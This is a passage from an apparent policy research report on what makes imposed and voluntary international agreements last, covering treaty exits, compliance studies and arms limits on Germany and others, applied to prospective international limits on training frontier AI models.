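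Japan's postwar constitution lasted because each side of Japanese politics had something to lose by reopening it. The left wanted to keep Article 9, which renounces war. Conservatives disliked Article 9 but valued the emperor's continued role, and they never had the two-thirds majority in parliament that an amendment required. The American alliance and Japan's rapid economic growth probably also helped. An imposed AI agreement might also survive if it gave influential domestic groups, such as chip buyers or safety researchers, a reason to defend it.

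### From ceasefires to limits on AI

Like states observing a ceasefire, AI rivals would each fear that the other was using the pause to prepare, as Israel and the Arab states did in 1948. A state that accepted an AI pause only under pressure could stockpile chips, train engineers and plan its next models without breaking a rule that covered only model training. When the pressure eased, it might be better placed to race than before.

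But returning to war plainly brings losses, while returning to an AI race may look attractive. In the example of A and B, the losses from fighting create room for agreement, since any settlement that gives A between 60 and 80 satisfies both. If fighting brought no losses, only a settlement that gave A exactly 70 would do. The danger of an AI catastrophe could have the same effect as the losses from war, but only for governments that believe in it. A government that does not will see little reason to accept less than it expects to win by racing.

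AI rivals also have no battles from which to learn who would win. They can compare published models, but a state may hide its best ones, and each side may sincerely believe it is ahead. Werner and Yuen's results suggest that agreements made under such uncertainty are less likely to last. A breakthrough after signing could also change the likely winner, and a secret one would change only one side's expectations.

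The pressure would also come from a different source. In the ceasefire studies, the outsiders were third parties, and they mostly pressed weaker states. In Min's data, outside pressure accounted for 59% of the talks in wars between minor powers, but only 20% in wars that involved a major power. No third party is strong enough to force both the United States and China to limit their AI. Each could press the other, but a threat from a rival may be harder to accept than one from a mediator, and a rival's penalties would be harder to distinguish from an attempt to win.

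Finally, a broken ceasefire is usually easy to see because fighting resumes, whereas a state could break an AI limit in a secret data centre. Researchers who measured AI agreements the way they measure ceasefires might therefore count a broken agreement as a lasting one.

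## Exits from international organisations and treaties

A state that lawfully leaves a treaty must normally give written notice, so researchers can count exits much more reliably than violations, which can be kept secret. They cannot use these counts to compare voluntary and imposed agreements directly, because most of the members covered joined voluntarily or for benefits such as loans. The counts do show how often willing members leave, and why. Exits are rare, about half of the states that leave come back, and most studies find that organisations with tougher enforcement do not lose more members.

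### How often states leave

*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 387 withdrawals by states from international organisations between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. Including suspensions, in which the other members exclude a state, there have been 488 exits since 1914, across 198 countries and 534 organisations. The count covers only bodies with a founding treaty, at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. Withdrawals have not become more frequent in recent years, although there are now many more organisations to leave.

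Exits from treaties are also rare. Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* counts 572 cases between 1945 and 2010 in which one state left a multilateral treaty that continued to bind the others. States ratified such treaties 74,255 times over the same period, or about 130 ratifications for every exit. This ratio is not a hazard rate, because it doesn't account for how long each state had been in a treaty, and a state that ratified in 2009 had little time to leave by 2010. The count also excludes treaties that members ended together, so it omits the 1991 collapse of the Warsaw Pact, the best-known pressured alliance.

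Few of these treaties restricted anything that governments considered decisive for their power, whereas a limit on AI might. Many also required little of their members, who therefore had little reason to leave.

### Leaving as a way to bargain

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas argue that states usually leave an organisation, or threaten to, because they want to change it. Its founders compromised on rules that suited them at the time, but their power and preferences later shifted. A dissatisfied member first seeks change through its votes, its money and ordinary diplomacy. If these fail, it may threaten to leave. States carry out only about 10% of such threats. In 2018, for example, the United States announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the rules for international mail. It negotiated lower costs and cancelled its exit before the waiting period ended.

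States are most likely to leave when their preferences have moved away from the other members' or when their power is declining. A declining state has more leverage now than it will have later, while a rising one can wait and negotiate from a stronger position. In the model by Broner and colleagues, by contrast, the rising power leaves.

Both patterns could be real if they apply to different agreements. A rising state has reason to wait if it expects the other members to give it better terms, but not if a stronger state is holding it to fixed terms. A voluntary AI agreement would then be most at risk from a member losing its lead, and an imposed one from a member catching up, though nobody has tested this.

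A threat to leave is weak evidence that an agreement is about to end, and even an actual exit may be temporary. The United States announced in 1983 that it would leave UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, and returned in 2003. It left again in 2018, returned in 2023, and is due to leave for a third time on 31 December 2026. UNESCO could continue for twenty years without a member, but a state might need only a year or two outside an AI agreement to build the system that the agreement was meant to prevent.

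Leaving also damages a state's relations with the remaining members. Schmidt compared how often those members ratified new agreements with the departing state before and after it left, using states outside the treaty as a comparison group. In the seven years after an exit, the remaining members ratified 7.9% fewer agreements with that state, and outsiders did not react in the same way. After exits from security and economic treaties, the remaining members also ratified fewer agreements with it on other subjects.

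Leaving even a voluntary agreement with no appointed enforcer therefore brings some penalty, which grows with the number of members. But a government that thought it could win a decisive lead in AI would be very unlikely to stay in a treaty just to avoid losing 7.9% of its future agreements.

### Whether tough enforcement drives members away

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas tested in several ways whether states leave strict organisations more often than lenient ones, as states should if they resented rules that others could force on them. They found no systematic link between an organisation's authority and withdrawals from it. Their earlier article, *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024), cites a 2021 study by Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild that found more exits from organisations with greater authority, but also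 a 2024 study by Dijkstra and Ghassim that found no relationship.

Selection may explain why the link is weak or absent. States tend not to join an organisation if they expect to resent its enforcement, and the strictest organisations are often the most valuable to belong to. Despite its loan conditions, the International Monetary Fund lost only three members during the Cold War. Poland left in 1950 under Soviet pressure, Cuba in 1964 after defaulting on its loans, and Indonesia in 1965 over a dispute at the United Nations. Indonesia rejoined within two years and Poland in 1986. Strong enforcement evidently doesn't have to drive away states that accepted it when they joined, though the finding doesn't extend to states that never accepted it.

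Individual cases show that punishing a member can lead it to leave. After military coups in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, the West African regional bloc suspended all three, and they responded by leaving and forming their own alliance. South Africa left the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization in the 1960s, when other African states were trying to take away its vote because of apartheid. It returned in 1993, as apartheid was ending. In both cases, other members objected to how a government ruled its own country, and the government could not easily change that without losing power.

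Members of the International Whaling Commission came closer to imposing a rule on one another. In 1982 they voted to halt commercial whaling, against the wishes of several whaling states. Canada left the same year. Iceland left in 1992 and returned in 2002. Japan tried for decades to have the ban lifted and announced in 2018 that it would leave, after which the ban no longer applied to it. Japan had joined voluntarily and accepted that members could make such decisions. It opposed this one, but stayed for more than thirty years after the vote. If an AI treaty let a majority tighten its limits, outvoted states would be in the same position.

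### Whether other states follow

In their earlier research, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas identified contagion, in which one exit leads to others, as one of the main drivers of withdrawal. In their 2026 brief, they call contagion unusual and describe the vast majority of exits as one-offs. But they still say that other states are more likely to leave after an economically or politically powerful member does, which makes the two statements less contradictory than they sound.

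When one state leaves an organisation, other members sometimes stay and sometimes leave too, as the United Nations Industrial Development Organization shows. The United States, which provided a quarter of the budget, announced in 1995 that it would leave. The organisation cut staff and restructured, which persuaded Britain and Germany to stay, and Denmark and Switzerland promised extra money. Britain left in 2012, and eight other countries, including Denmark, followed over the next five years.

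Exits can also cluster without contagion. Several members may share a grievance, as the whaling states did, or one government may leave many bodies at once. Canada left three organisations in the early 2010s to save money. The largest clusters have come with geopolitical ruptures. Between 1949 and 1952, the Soviet Union and other communist states in Eastern Europe left global bodies, including the World Health Organization. Moscow had pressed Poland to leave the International Monetary Fund, so some of these exits were probably imposed, as membership of the Warsaw Pact was. A rival power could similarly press states to leave an AI agreement.

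### What an exit does to the organisation

Most organisations survive the loss of a member. In their 2024 article, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas followed 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014, of which 136 closed down. Withdrawals in general, whether one or several at once, did not clearly raise the risk of closure, but the loss of a founding member did. Their estimate implies that the risk was about 5.3 times as high in the year after a founder announced its exit, although the true figure could plausibly be from 1.4 to 20 times. The average risk is 0.7% a year, so an increase of that size would bring it to about 4%.

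A founder may also leave because an organisation is already in decline. The International Tin Council existed to keep tin prices up. In the early 1980s new technology reduced demand for tin, and producers outside the agreement sold more than the market could absorb. The United States and Brazil, both founders, did not sign the next agreement in 1982, and the organisation closed in 1990. It would probably have failed even if they had stayed.

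Surprisingly, losing an economically powerful member appeared to help organisations survive. Of the 51 organisations that lost one, 44 survived, and the estimated effect was to cut the risk of closure almost to zero. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that such an exit can prompt reform, unite the remaining members or end in the powerful state's return. The United States left 12 organisations between 1919 and 2011. None of them closed, and it rejoined six.

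There are two reasons to doubt that these exits do much to help organisations survive. An estimate that extreme usually means that no organisation in the data closed in the year after such an exit, which can easily happen when closures are so rare. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also found that organisations were more likely to survive if the departing state later returned, but a state can return only to an organisation that still exists.

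Organisations that control the supply of a commodity are a better guide to AI limits than most of the bodies in the data, because both depend on the largest producers. Australia, which mined about 30% of the world's bauxite, the ore used to make aluminium, announced in 1991 that it was leaving the International Bauxite Association. The association lost money and influence over the market, and closed later that decade. An agreement to cap the training of AI models would be similarly weakened if it lost the state with the most advanced chips. New technology and producers outside the agreement could also threaten it, as they did the Tin Council.

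### The right to leave

A right to leave makes exit easier, but it may also persuade more states to join. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, in *Insuring the weak*, modelled an organisation whose stronger members can change the rules after everyone has joined. Suppose membership is worth 5 to a weak state under the original rules. The stronger members could later outvote it and take benefits worth 8 from it, leaving it with −3. If the weak state foresees this and cannot leave, it will not join. If it can leave freely, the others can take at most 5 before it leaves, so it loses nothing by joining.

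The exit clause in this example protects the weak state even if no state ever uses it, so a clause that has gone unused for decades may still restrain the stronger members.

Daßler and colleagues looked at organisations founded between 1945 and 2014. Exit clauses were more common in those that decide by majority or weighted voting, where a state can be outvoted, than in those that require unanimity. This fits their argument but is indirect evidence, because it does not show that any state would have stayed out without the clause. They also cite the Eastern European countries that successfully demanded a right to leave the European Union when they were about to join it. The resulting clause, Article 50, probably made it easier for Britain to leave.

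Withdrawal clauses can also slow an exit. Under the UN climate convention, for instance, a state cannot give notice in its first three years, and its withdrawal takes effect a year after it gives notice. Most organisations have a waiting period of six months to a year, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas advise the remaining members to use it for negotiation. Under an AI treaty, a waiting period would also give those members time to prepare for an AI race.

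An imposed agreement is unlikely to include a free right to leave, because the states imposing it want to keep the weaker state in. By this reasoning, omitting that right also removes a restraint on their later demands and gives the weaker state more to resent.

### Approval at home and fixed terms

How a government approves an agreement might affect how long it lasts. In the United States, a formal treaty needs the support of two thirds of the Senate, while a president can make an executive agreement without that vote. The legal scholar Julian Nyarko studied American agreements from 1982 to 2012 and found that treaties were less likely than executive agreements to drop off the State Department's annual list of agreements in force. Nyarko concluded that a treaty signals a more serious commitment.

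Koremenos (2019) replied in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* that Nyarko had ignored how long each agreement was meant to last. Many executive agreements are short by design. Between 1957 and 1967, the United States and Taiwan made four agreements on American farm exports, each covering different goods and amounts. Nyarko's method would count the end of each as a failure, although the cooperation continued. Koremenos examined 76 American agreements from a random sample of international agreements registered with the UN. The executive agreements were far more likely than the treaties to have a fixed term and to deal with matters where conditions were hard to predict.

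Koremenos argues that in such conditions a fixed term can make a commitment more reliable. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 limited how much each country could export. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow. They could agree because they could renegotiate the deal when it expired. Members changed the shares in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% in the first agreement to 30.8% in the last. The agreements survived this substantial shift in market power. AI capabilities are at least as hard to predict as coffee harvests, so a fixed term might also suit an AI treaty, although a state that had pulled ahead could refuse to renew.

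A permanent treaty may also last because it requires little of its parties. Koremenos notes that the United States has ratified several human rights treaties of unlimited duration that hardly required it to change its behaviour. Given her objections, Nyarko's result is weak evidence that Senate approval itself makes agreements last. Leeds and Savun found that alliances requiring ratification were no less likely than other alliances to end in violation.

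### The American withdrawals of 2026

On 7 January 2026, President Trump ordered American agencies to withdraw from 66 international bodies. The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), lists 31 United Nations bodies and 35 others. For the UN bodies, withdrawal means the United States stops taking part in them or funding them, as far as the law permits.

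The list is long, but von Borzyskowski and Vabulas point out that it includes only a handful of the roughly 90 formal intergovernmental organisations to which the United States belongs. Most of the other non-UN bodies on the list are forums, coalitions, funds or programmes. Some entries, such as the United Nations University, have no member states, so the United States has no membership to give up. It is staying in the UN itself, where it has a veto in the Security Council, and in the World Bank, where it has the most votes. This fits the broader finding that states do not single out the most powerful organisations when they leave.

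The United States gave notice on 27 February 2026 that it was leaving the UN climate convention, effective a year later, according to the United Nations' depositary notice (2026). It has already left the Venice Commission, which advises on constitutional law. In September it also gave notice that it was leaving a European anti-corruption group that was not on the January list, and it was considering further exits, according to ABC News' *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel in latest shift* (2026).

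Formal exit dates can be misleading because cooperation often ends earlier. *Retreating from Internationalism* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) noted that the order's practical effect was hard to measure, partly because the United States had already been disengaging from some of the bodies. For example, it had failed to submit the emissions inventory that the climate convention requires (Freedman, Nilsen and Waldenberg, *Trump moves to pull US out of bedrock global climate treaty*, 2026).

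The climate convention is also a small test of the dispute between Nyarko and Koremenos. The Senate approved it in 1992, and the United States will have stayed in it for more than three decades by the time it leaves. Presidents joined the Paris climate agreement of 2015 without a Senate vote, and the United States has left it twice, most recently in January 2026. The contrast supports Nyarko, but the convention does not require the United States to cut emissions, which supports Koremenos. Senate approval did not stop Trump from giving notice of withdrawal, although it is legally unclear whether a president acting alone can leave such a treaty.

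As of November 2026, no other country had followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement or asked to leave the UN climate convention, according to André Corrêa do Lago, president of the previous year's UN climate summit (Meia Hora, *COP30 fortaleceu multilateralismo, diz Corrêa do Lago*, 2026). It is early to judge whether others will, since the domino effect in the industrial development organisation took five years.

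The International Criminal Court has done worse at keeping its members. In a joint statement published by Lawyers' Rights Watch Canada as *Wave of Withdrawals and New US Campaign Threaten Victims' Access to Justice*, 136 civil society groups warned of a series of exits from the court and of an American campaign, launched in July 2026, to dismantle it. The United States is not a member, so its campaign is outside pressure. The departing states may also have had their own grievances.

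None of the 66 bodies deals specifically with AI. The closest is the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights on the internet. The United States was not among the 25 governments that backed the coalition's June 2025 statement on AI and human rights (Digital Policy Alert, *Freedom Online Coalition adopted joint statement on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, 2025), and it formally notified the coalition of its withdrawal in February 2026. According to Digital Watch's *US exit from global bodies leaves digital governance mostly intact*, the United States stayed in most of the main technology bodies, including the International Telecommunication Union, because they are useful for projecting American power.

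The coalition has said that the United States may return, and it still works on AI. CADE's *Freedom Online Coalition calls for rights-based AI governance at UN dialogue* describes its statement on the UN's first global dialogue on AI governance, held in July 2026. The coalition can issue statements without the United States, but a cap on training the most capable AI models would achieve little without American participation.

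## Studies of treaty compliance

Most states stay in the treaties they join, and most appear to follow the rules. This would be good news for a voluntary AI agreement if states complied because they had agreed to. But they may have agreed only because they already planned to comply, in which case the agreement adds little and may not keep them complying once their plans change. Dal Bó and colleagues could separate these explanations in the laboratory by having a computer overrule some votes at random. Researchers can't assign treaties at random, so they have had to rely on statistics, and their answers differ widely.

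### Management or enforcement

Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes argued in 1993 that states keep most of their treaty promises and seldom break them on purpose. They attributed violations to vague rules, to governments that lack the means to carry out what they signed, and to social or economic changes that no government controls. They considered punishment unfair and expensive, and warned that it can set off a series of retaliations. They preferred technical and financial help, better ways of settling disputes, and more openness about members' actions. Openness would also discourage the rare deliberate violation, because a state gains less from cheating if others are likely to find out.

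Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) called this the managerial school in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They accepted its evidence of high compliance but disputed what it proved. They imagined a school board member checking whether cuts to rehearsals have harmed the local orchestras. She finds that they make about as few mistakes in concerts as orchestras in a district that made no cuts, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the local orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Similarly, states may comply with treaties because they choose ones that require little of them, since they rarely spend years negotiating rules that they expect to break.

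A treaty's depth is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Downs and colleagues argued that shallow treaties need little enforcement because states gain almost nothing by cheating on them, and that deep treaties need much more. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. Both benefit if both cut their tariffs, but each does better still if only the other cuts. As the agreed cut gets larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty. A threat to suspend the treaty for two periods is enough to deter cheating on a cut of 5%, but even a threat to suspend it forever works only for cuts of up to about 37%. These figures depend on how patient the countries are.

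An AI treaty could be shallow or deep in the same way. States could easily keep a promise not to train models ten times larger than any that developers plan to build. But if they promised not to train models larger than today's, a state that cheated could gain a large lead.

The tariff treaty needs no outside enforcer because the only threat is that the other country will stop cutting its own tariffs. States can also volunteer for tougher enforcement. Members of the World Trade Organization, for example, accept that if they break its rules, it may authorise other members to retaliate against them.

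### A promise about foreign payments

The most closely studied test of these views is Article VIII of the founding treaty of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), under which countries agree not to restrict payments for imports, interest and other everyday dealings with foreigners. Governments are often tempted to restrict such payments when foreign currency runs short. The commitment is voluntary, since members choose when to accept Article VIII and the IMF neither pays them to accept it nor punishes them for refusing. Once they have accepted, they cannot formally withdraw, but they can still fail to comply. The Dominican Republic, for example, restricted payments in every year from 1967 to 1997 despite having accepted Article VIII.

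*International Law and State Behavior* (Simmons 2000) and *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) draw very different conclusions from the same records, which cover up to 133 countries over those three decades. Countries that had accepted Article VIII restricted payments in 26% of the years observed, and countries that had not did so in 76%. The papers disagree about how much of this 50-point gap is due to the promise.

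Simmons compared countries in similar economic conditions that had lifted their restrictions equally recently. In the main comparison, a country had an 87% chance of restricting payments without the commitment and a 69% chance with it. The effect peaked at about 27 percentage points two years after a country lifted its restrictions, and disappeared after about six years. Simmons attributed the effect to reputation, because a government that breaks a formal promise loses more of investors' trust than one that never made it. The IMF did little to enforce the rule, and countries borrowing from it were more likely to have restrictions.

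One of these results fits the managerial view badly. Signatories with more capable bureaucracies were more likely to break the promise, probably because controlling payments takes administrative skill. A lack of capacity can explain why a state fails to clean up a river, but it is less likely to explain why a state does something it promised not to do. Most proposed AI limits are promises not to do something, although a weak government might still break one by failing to notice what its companies were training.

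Von Stein objected that the IMF usually urges a country to sign only after it has removed most or all of its restrictions on payments. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in the four years before signing. Some reasons for both signing and removing restrictions, such as a government's belief in open markets, are hard to measure. Von Stein therefore used a model that accounts for unmeasured causes. Some countries sign even though their measured conditions would not predict it. If these countries also restrict payments less than those conditions would predict, the model attributes this to an unmeasured cause and its estimate of the treaty's effect is lower.

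With this correction, signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in a country's first year without them and had almost no effect after that. Von Stein calculated that selection accounted for between 31% and 95% of the effect that standard methods would find. On this account, Article VIII mainly screens countries, because the effort needed to qualify keeps out those that would not comply.

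Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain its members, since even a sincere government will meet temptations it did not foresee. They added that countries may lift restrictions early because they plan to sign, so the treaty may have caused some of the improvement before signing. But von Stein had pointed out that restrictions became more common again a couple of years after signing, which would be strange if countries were trying to build a reputation. Even long before signing, future signatories also had fewer restrictions than countries that never signed.

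Simmons and Hopkins then tested von Stein's model by removing its correction for hidden causes and changing nothing else. The estimated effect rose by only about 4 points. Most of the disagreement came from other choices, such as how to allow for the time since a country's last restrictions. Simmons and Hopkins also found that the model could not produce reliable estimates because one variable perfectly identified the countries that had already signed.

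Their own method was matching, which Pechenkina also used to study ceasefires. They paired countries that signed with countries that did not sign but had similar economies and the same record of restrictions over the previous four years. Signing reduced the chance of restrictions by about 18 percentage points in the year of signing, though the true effect could have been zero. The reduction in the following year was 24 points, with a plausible range of 4 to 43.

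However, Simmons and Hopkins could match only 42 to 47 of the 66 signatories they studied, and the matched countries were unusual. In one matched sample, 66% of signatories still had restrictions in the year before signing, about twice the share von Stein found among signatories in general. The 24-point effect may therefore apply mainly to countries that signed before reforming, which had the most left to change.

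Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018), in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, revisited the dispute with a model that also allows for hidden causes but makes fewer assumptions about how they work. They estimated that signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 5.9 percentage points for countries that signed, and would have reduced it by 10.5 points for countries that did not. Signatories therefore had less to change, as von Stein argued, but signing still had an effect, as Simmons argued, and that effect lasted at least ten years.

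| Estimate | Fall in the chance of restrictions |
|---|---|
| Simple comparison, no adjustment | 50 points |
| Simmons | 18 points in the main comparison, 27 at its peak |
| von Stein | 13 points in the first year without restrictions, then almost none |
| Simmons and Hopkins | 18 points in the year of signing, 24 the year after |
| Braumoeller and colleagues | 6 points for countries that signed |

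If the lowest of these averages is right, the promise itself explains only about an eighth of the simple gap. That could be an underestimate, because the model adjusts for how recently a country had restrictions. A promise that prevents restrictions this year also makes them less likely next year, and the adjusted estimate leaves out some of that later benefit.

*When Preferences and Commitments Collide* (Grieco, Gelpi and Warren, 2009) found that a shift from right to left in a country's government weakened the effect of Article VIII but did not remove it. This is encouraging for voluntary agreements, although a government might expect to gain far more by winning an AI race than by restricting payments.

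### Treaties on sulphur and ozone

The Helsinki Protocol of 1985 committed its members to cut sulphur emissions, which cause acid rain, by 30% from their 1980 levels by 1993. The Oslo Protocol of 1994 set further targets for each country. *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2016) cites two studies, Finus and Tjotta (2003) and Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005), which found that the protocols produced no cuts beyond those that countries would have made anyway. Aakvik and Tjotta (2011) also found no evidence that the protocols reduced emissions. A country could therefore comply fully with such a treaty even if the treaty had no effect on its emissions.

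The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, permitted trade sanctions on violators and restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. Richer members also paid into a fund that helped poorer ones stop using the chemicals. States that wanted the limits anyway therefore joined voluntarily, while those that joined for the money were induced and those that joined to avoid losing trade were pressured. Every member of the United Nations has since ratified the treaty, so a treaty with penalties can attract every state. One case cannot show how much of the participation was due to the threats, the money or the invention of substitute chemicals.

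Barrett's models of coalitions suggested that states usually have to choose between a treaty with many members and one that asks a lot of them. In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (2013), Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues thought this was too simple, because a treaty can be demanding in some ways and helpful in others. They counted how many states had ratified each of 211 global environmental treaties by 2006 and estimated how that number varied with the treaty's terms.

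| Feature of the treaty | Expected effect on ratifications | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Precise duties, such as numerical targets | Fewer | 30% fewer |
| Monitoring | Fewer | No clear effect |
| Enforcement | Fewer | No clear effect |
| Procedure for settling disputes | More | 29% more |
| Assistance open to all members | More | 79% more |
| Assistance for developing countries | More | 648% more |
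| Its own secretariat | More | 34% fewer |

Bernauer and colleagues found that precise duties discouraged states from joining treaties, as they had expected, while assistance and dispute settlement encouraged them to join. Monitoring and enforcement did not deter states, which resembles von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's finding that members do not leave strict organisations more often. But Bernauer and colleagues recorded only whether a treaty had such clauses, and acknowledged that many may be too weak to concern states. They suggested that the surprising result for secretariats arose because treaties that have them tend to be more ambitious.

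The effects multiply in this model, so a treaty with both precise duties and assistance for developing countries would have about five times as many members as one with neither (0.70 × 7.48). Assistance probably doesn't cause all of that difference, because negotiators who want worldwide membership have the most reason to offer it. Money would matter less in an AI treaty, since the states with the most advanced AI are rich or have large economies. Access to chips or to another state's models might attract them more.

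These estimates of ratification show which terms attract members, but not whether those members comply or how long they stay.

### Why governments sign treaties they may break

Battaglini and Harstad asked why governments negotiate treaties with penalties too small to guarantee compliance. In their model, a government agrees with a foreign country to cut pollution and to accept a penalty if it does not. The winner of a subsequent election then decides whether to make the cut or take the penalty.

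Suppose the cut would cost a "green" party 2, a "brown" party 8 and the median voter, whose vote decides the election, 5. With a penalty of 9 for not making the cut, both parties would make it, so the treaty gives voters no reason to prefer either. With a penalty of 6, only the green party would make it. The median voter would rather bear a cost of 5 than a penalty of 6, and so has a reason to vote green. A green government that wants to be re-elected will therefore choose a penalty of 6 over one of 9.

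A brown government can use the same strategy with a penalty of 4. The green party would still make the cut and the brown party would still refuse, but the median voter would now prefer the penalty to the cut. Battaglini and Harstad showed that if re-election matters enough, governments of both kinds sign weak treaties even when a strong one would be better for everyone. These governments also promise larger cuts than they otherwise would, to compensate for the chance that the cuts never happen. Canada, for example, ratified the Kyoto Protocol and later abandoned it.

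The evidence for this model is preliminary, but the model gives a reason to distrust ambitious treaties with small penalties for violations. An American president might sign such an AI treaty partly because voters would dislike the other party's plan to break it. The United States would then comply fully until that party won power. The model relies on competitive elections, so it does not apply to China.

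### Judging an AI agreement by its compliance record

Suppose ten states promise not to train AI models above a certain size, and after five years inspectors have found no violations. If the inspectors could not have missed a large training run, this would prove that the states kept their promise, but not that the promise restrained them. Larger models might have been too expensive, or developers might have found better ways to improve small ones. Likewise, companies that keep voluntary AI pledges might have acted the same way without them.

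To judge the treaty's effect, we would need to know what each member would have built without it. The best evidence would be a record of developers' plans from before the negotiations began. A record made on the day of signing would be too late, because states may change their plans to join, as Simmons and Hopkins thought some IMF members had done.

Statistical comparisons would be of little help. Simmons and Hopkins searched 1,634 six-year periods for countries that resembled the signatories, but found no match for about a third of the signatories. Only a few states can train frontier AI models, and if they all joined an agreement, there would be no comparable outsiders. Researchers would have to rely on individual decisions, such as a government stopping a training run that a company had already paid for.

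A record of full compliance could be useful even if the treaty had only screened its members. Rivals would learn which governments were willing to accept inspection and had no urgent wish to exceed the limit, which might calm a race. But they would learn little about how those governments would behave if a breakthrough made larger models much more valuable. Compliance after such a breakthrough, or after an election brought critics of the treaty to power, would be much better evidence than five years of compliance without either event.

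Compliance with an imposed agreement can give us more confidence that the agreement changed a state's behaviour. If the state had openly planned to build larger models and stopped only when others forced it to, selection could hardly explain the change. But it might comply only as long as the enforcer was willing to punish violations, as membership of the Warsaw Pact lasted only while the Soviet Union was willing to enforce it.

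## Arms limits forced on states and arms limits negotiated by them

Arms limits are closer to AI limits than most of the agreements covered so far, because they restrict things that governments think could decide a war. Neither imposed nor negotiated arms limits have consistently lasted longer. The limits that the winners of two wars imposed on Germany in 1919 and on Iraq in 1991 lasted 15 and 12 years. The limits on warships that five naval powers negotiated lasted 13 years, and those on missile defences between the United States and the Soviet Union lasted almost 30. The longest-lasting limits in the table began with defeat in the Second World War.

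| Limit | Who set the terms | Who enforced them | How breaches came to light | Main strain | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Treaty of Versailles | The victors | Allied inspectors and troops | Inspections, informers, a press leak | Allied divisions, then Hitler | 1920–1935, openly repudiated |
| Iraq, Resolution 687 | UN Security Council | UN inspectors, sanctions, air strikes | Inspections, a defector | Sanctions with no clear end | 1991–2003, ended by invasion |
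| Washington Naval Treaty | Five naval powers | No one, but rivals could build more ships | Naval intelligence | Military influence in Japan | 1923–1936, expired after Japan's notice |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | United States and Soviet Union | No one, but each could respond in kind | Satellites | Soviet collapse | 1972–2002, United States left |
| Finland, peace treaty | The victors | Britain and the Soviet Union, loosely | Finland reinterpreted the terms openly | New weapons | 1947–1990 |
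| West Germany's renunciation of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | West Germany and its allies | A European agency and the allies | No known production | Soviet nuclear threat | Since 1955 |
| Japan, Article 9 | American occupiers | Japanese politics and courts | Open debate | Korean War, later China's rise | Since 1947 |

We cannot estimate a hazard rate from these few well-known cases. Historians study Versailles partly because its failure was so disastrous, and Article 9 partly because its survival is so unusual. Tanner (1992), in *From Versailles to Baghdad*, a collection from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), noted that surprisingly few wars have led to formal arms limits on the loser. Victors find such limits attractive when a war ends before they have destroyed the loser's forces, so the states subject to them are often those most able to rearm.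 This selection effect makes imposed limits look more fragile.

### Germany after 1919

The German parliament accepted the Treaty of Versailles under threat of Allied invasion and continued blockade, according to German History in Documents and Images' *The Versailles Treaty*. The treaty cut the army to 100,000 men and banned conscription, tanks, submarines, military aircraft and chemical weapons. Its inspection clauses, reprinted in the US State Department's *Inter-Allied Commissions of Control*, let Allied inspectors go anywhere in Germany as often as they wished, at Germany's expense.

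Inspectors made 33,381 visits in the 39 and a half months they were active, or about 28 a day. By the spring of 1922 Germany had destroyed nearly six million rifles and more than 100,000 machine guns. After a five-month general inspection, the Allies found that Germany had complied with 95% of the terms.

The other 5% mattered disproportionately. The German army secretly kept its general staff, which the treaty had abolished. It also worked with the Soviet Union to build tanks at Kazan, test poison gas at Saratov and train pilots at Lipetsk. Germany was therefore learning to make and use new weapons while it destroyed its old ones. A state that surrendered its AI chips but kept its engineers and its best algorithms could do the same.

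Tanner doubted that these violations explain Germany's strength in the late 1930s. With all its illegally trained men, Germany still could not have matched even France's active forces, so the limits did keep Germany weak for a time.

Threats worked while the Allies were united. In 1921 they threatened to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, and Germany sped up its disarmament. But when France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr in 1923 over unpaid reparations, Germans responded with passive resistance, and inspections stopped for almost two years.

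The victors were divided over enforcing the Treaty of Versailles's arms limits on Germany. The United States had never ratified the treaty and sent no inspectors. France wanted lasting control over Germany, while Britain wanted to bring it back into normal diplomacy. In 1923 the Allies changed the inspection commission's voting rule from majority to unanimity, which gave British officers a veto, and the commission's work slowed.

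In December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* revealed that the German military had been producing aircraft and poison gas in the Soviet Union. The Allies still withdrew their inspectors at the end of January 1927. When the French marshal Ferdinand Foch announced that Germany had fully disarmed, TIME's *Momentous Transition* said that this was untrue and that Foch knew it.

The inspectors left Germany in 1927, and the last occupation troops left in 1930. The limits remained on paper until March 1935, when Hitler announced the return of conscription. Three months later, Britain signed an agreement that allowed Germany a navy 35% as large as Britain's.

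Tanner gave two explanations for the failure: coercion prevents arms limits from becoming lasting agreements, and the victors never disarmed. He stressed the second more in his conclusion. The treaty had presented German disarmament as the first step towards limits for all nations, so Germans could say that the victors had broken their promise. If the victors' failure to disarm was the main cause, they might have made the German limits last longer by accepting some of their own.

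### Iraq after 1991

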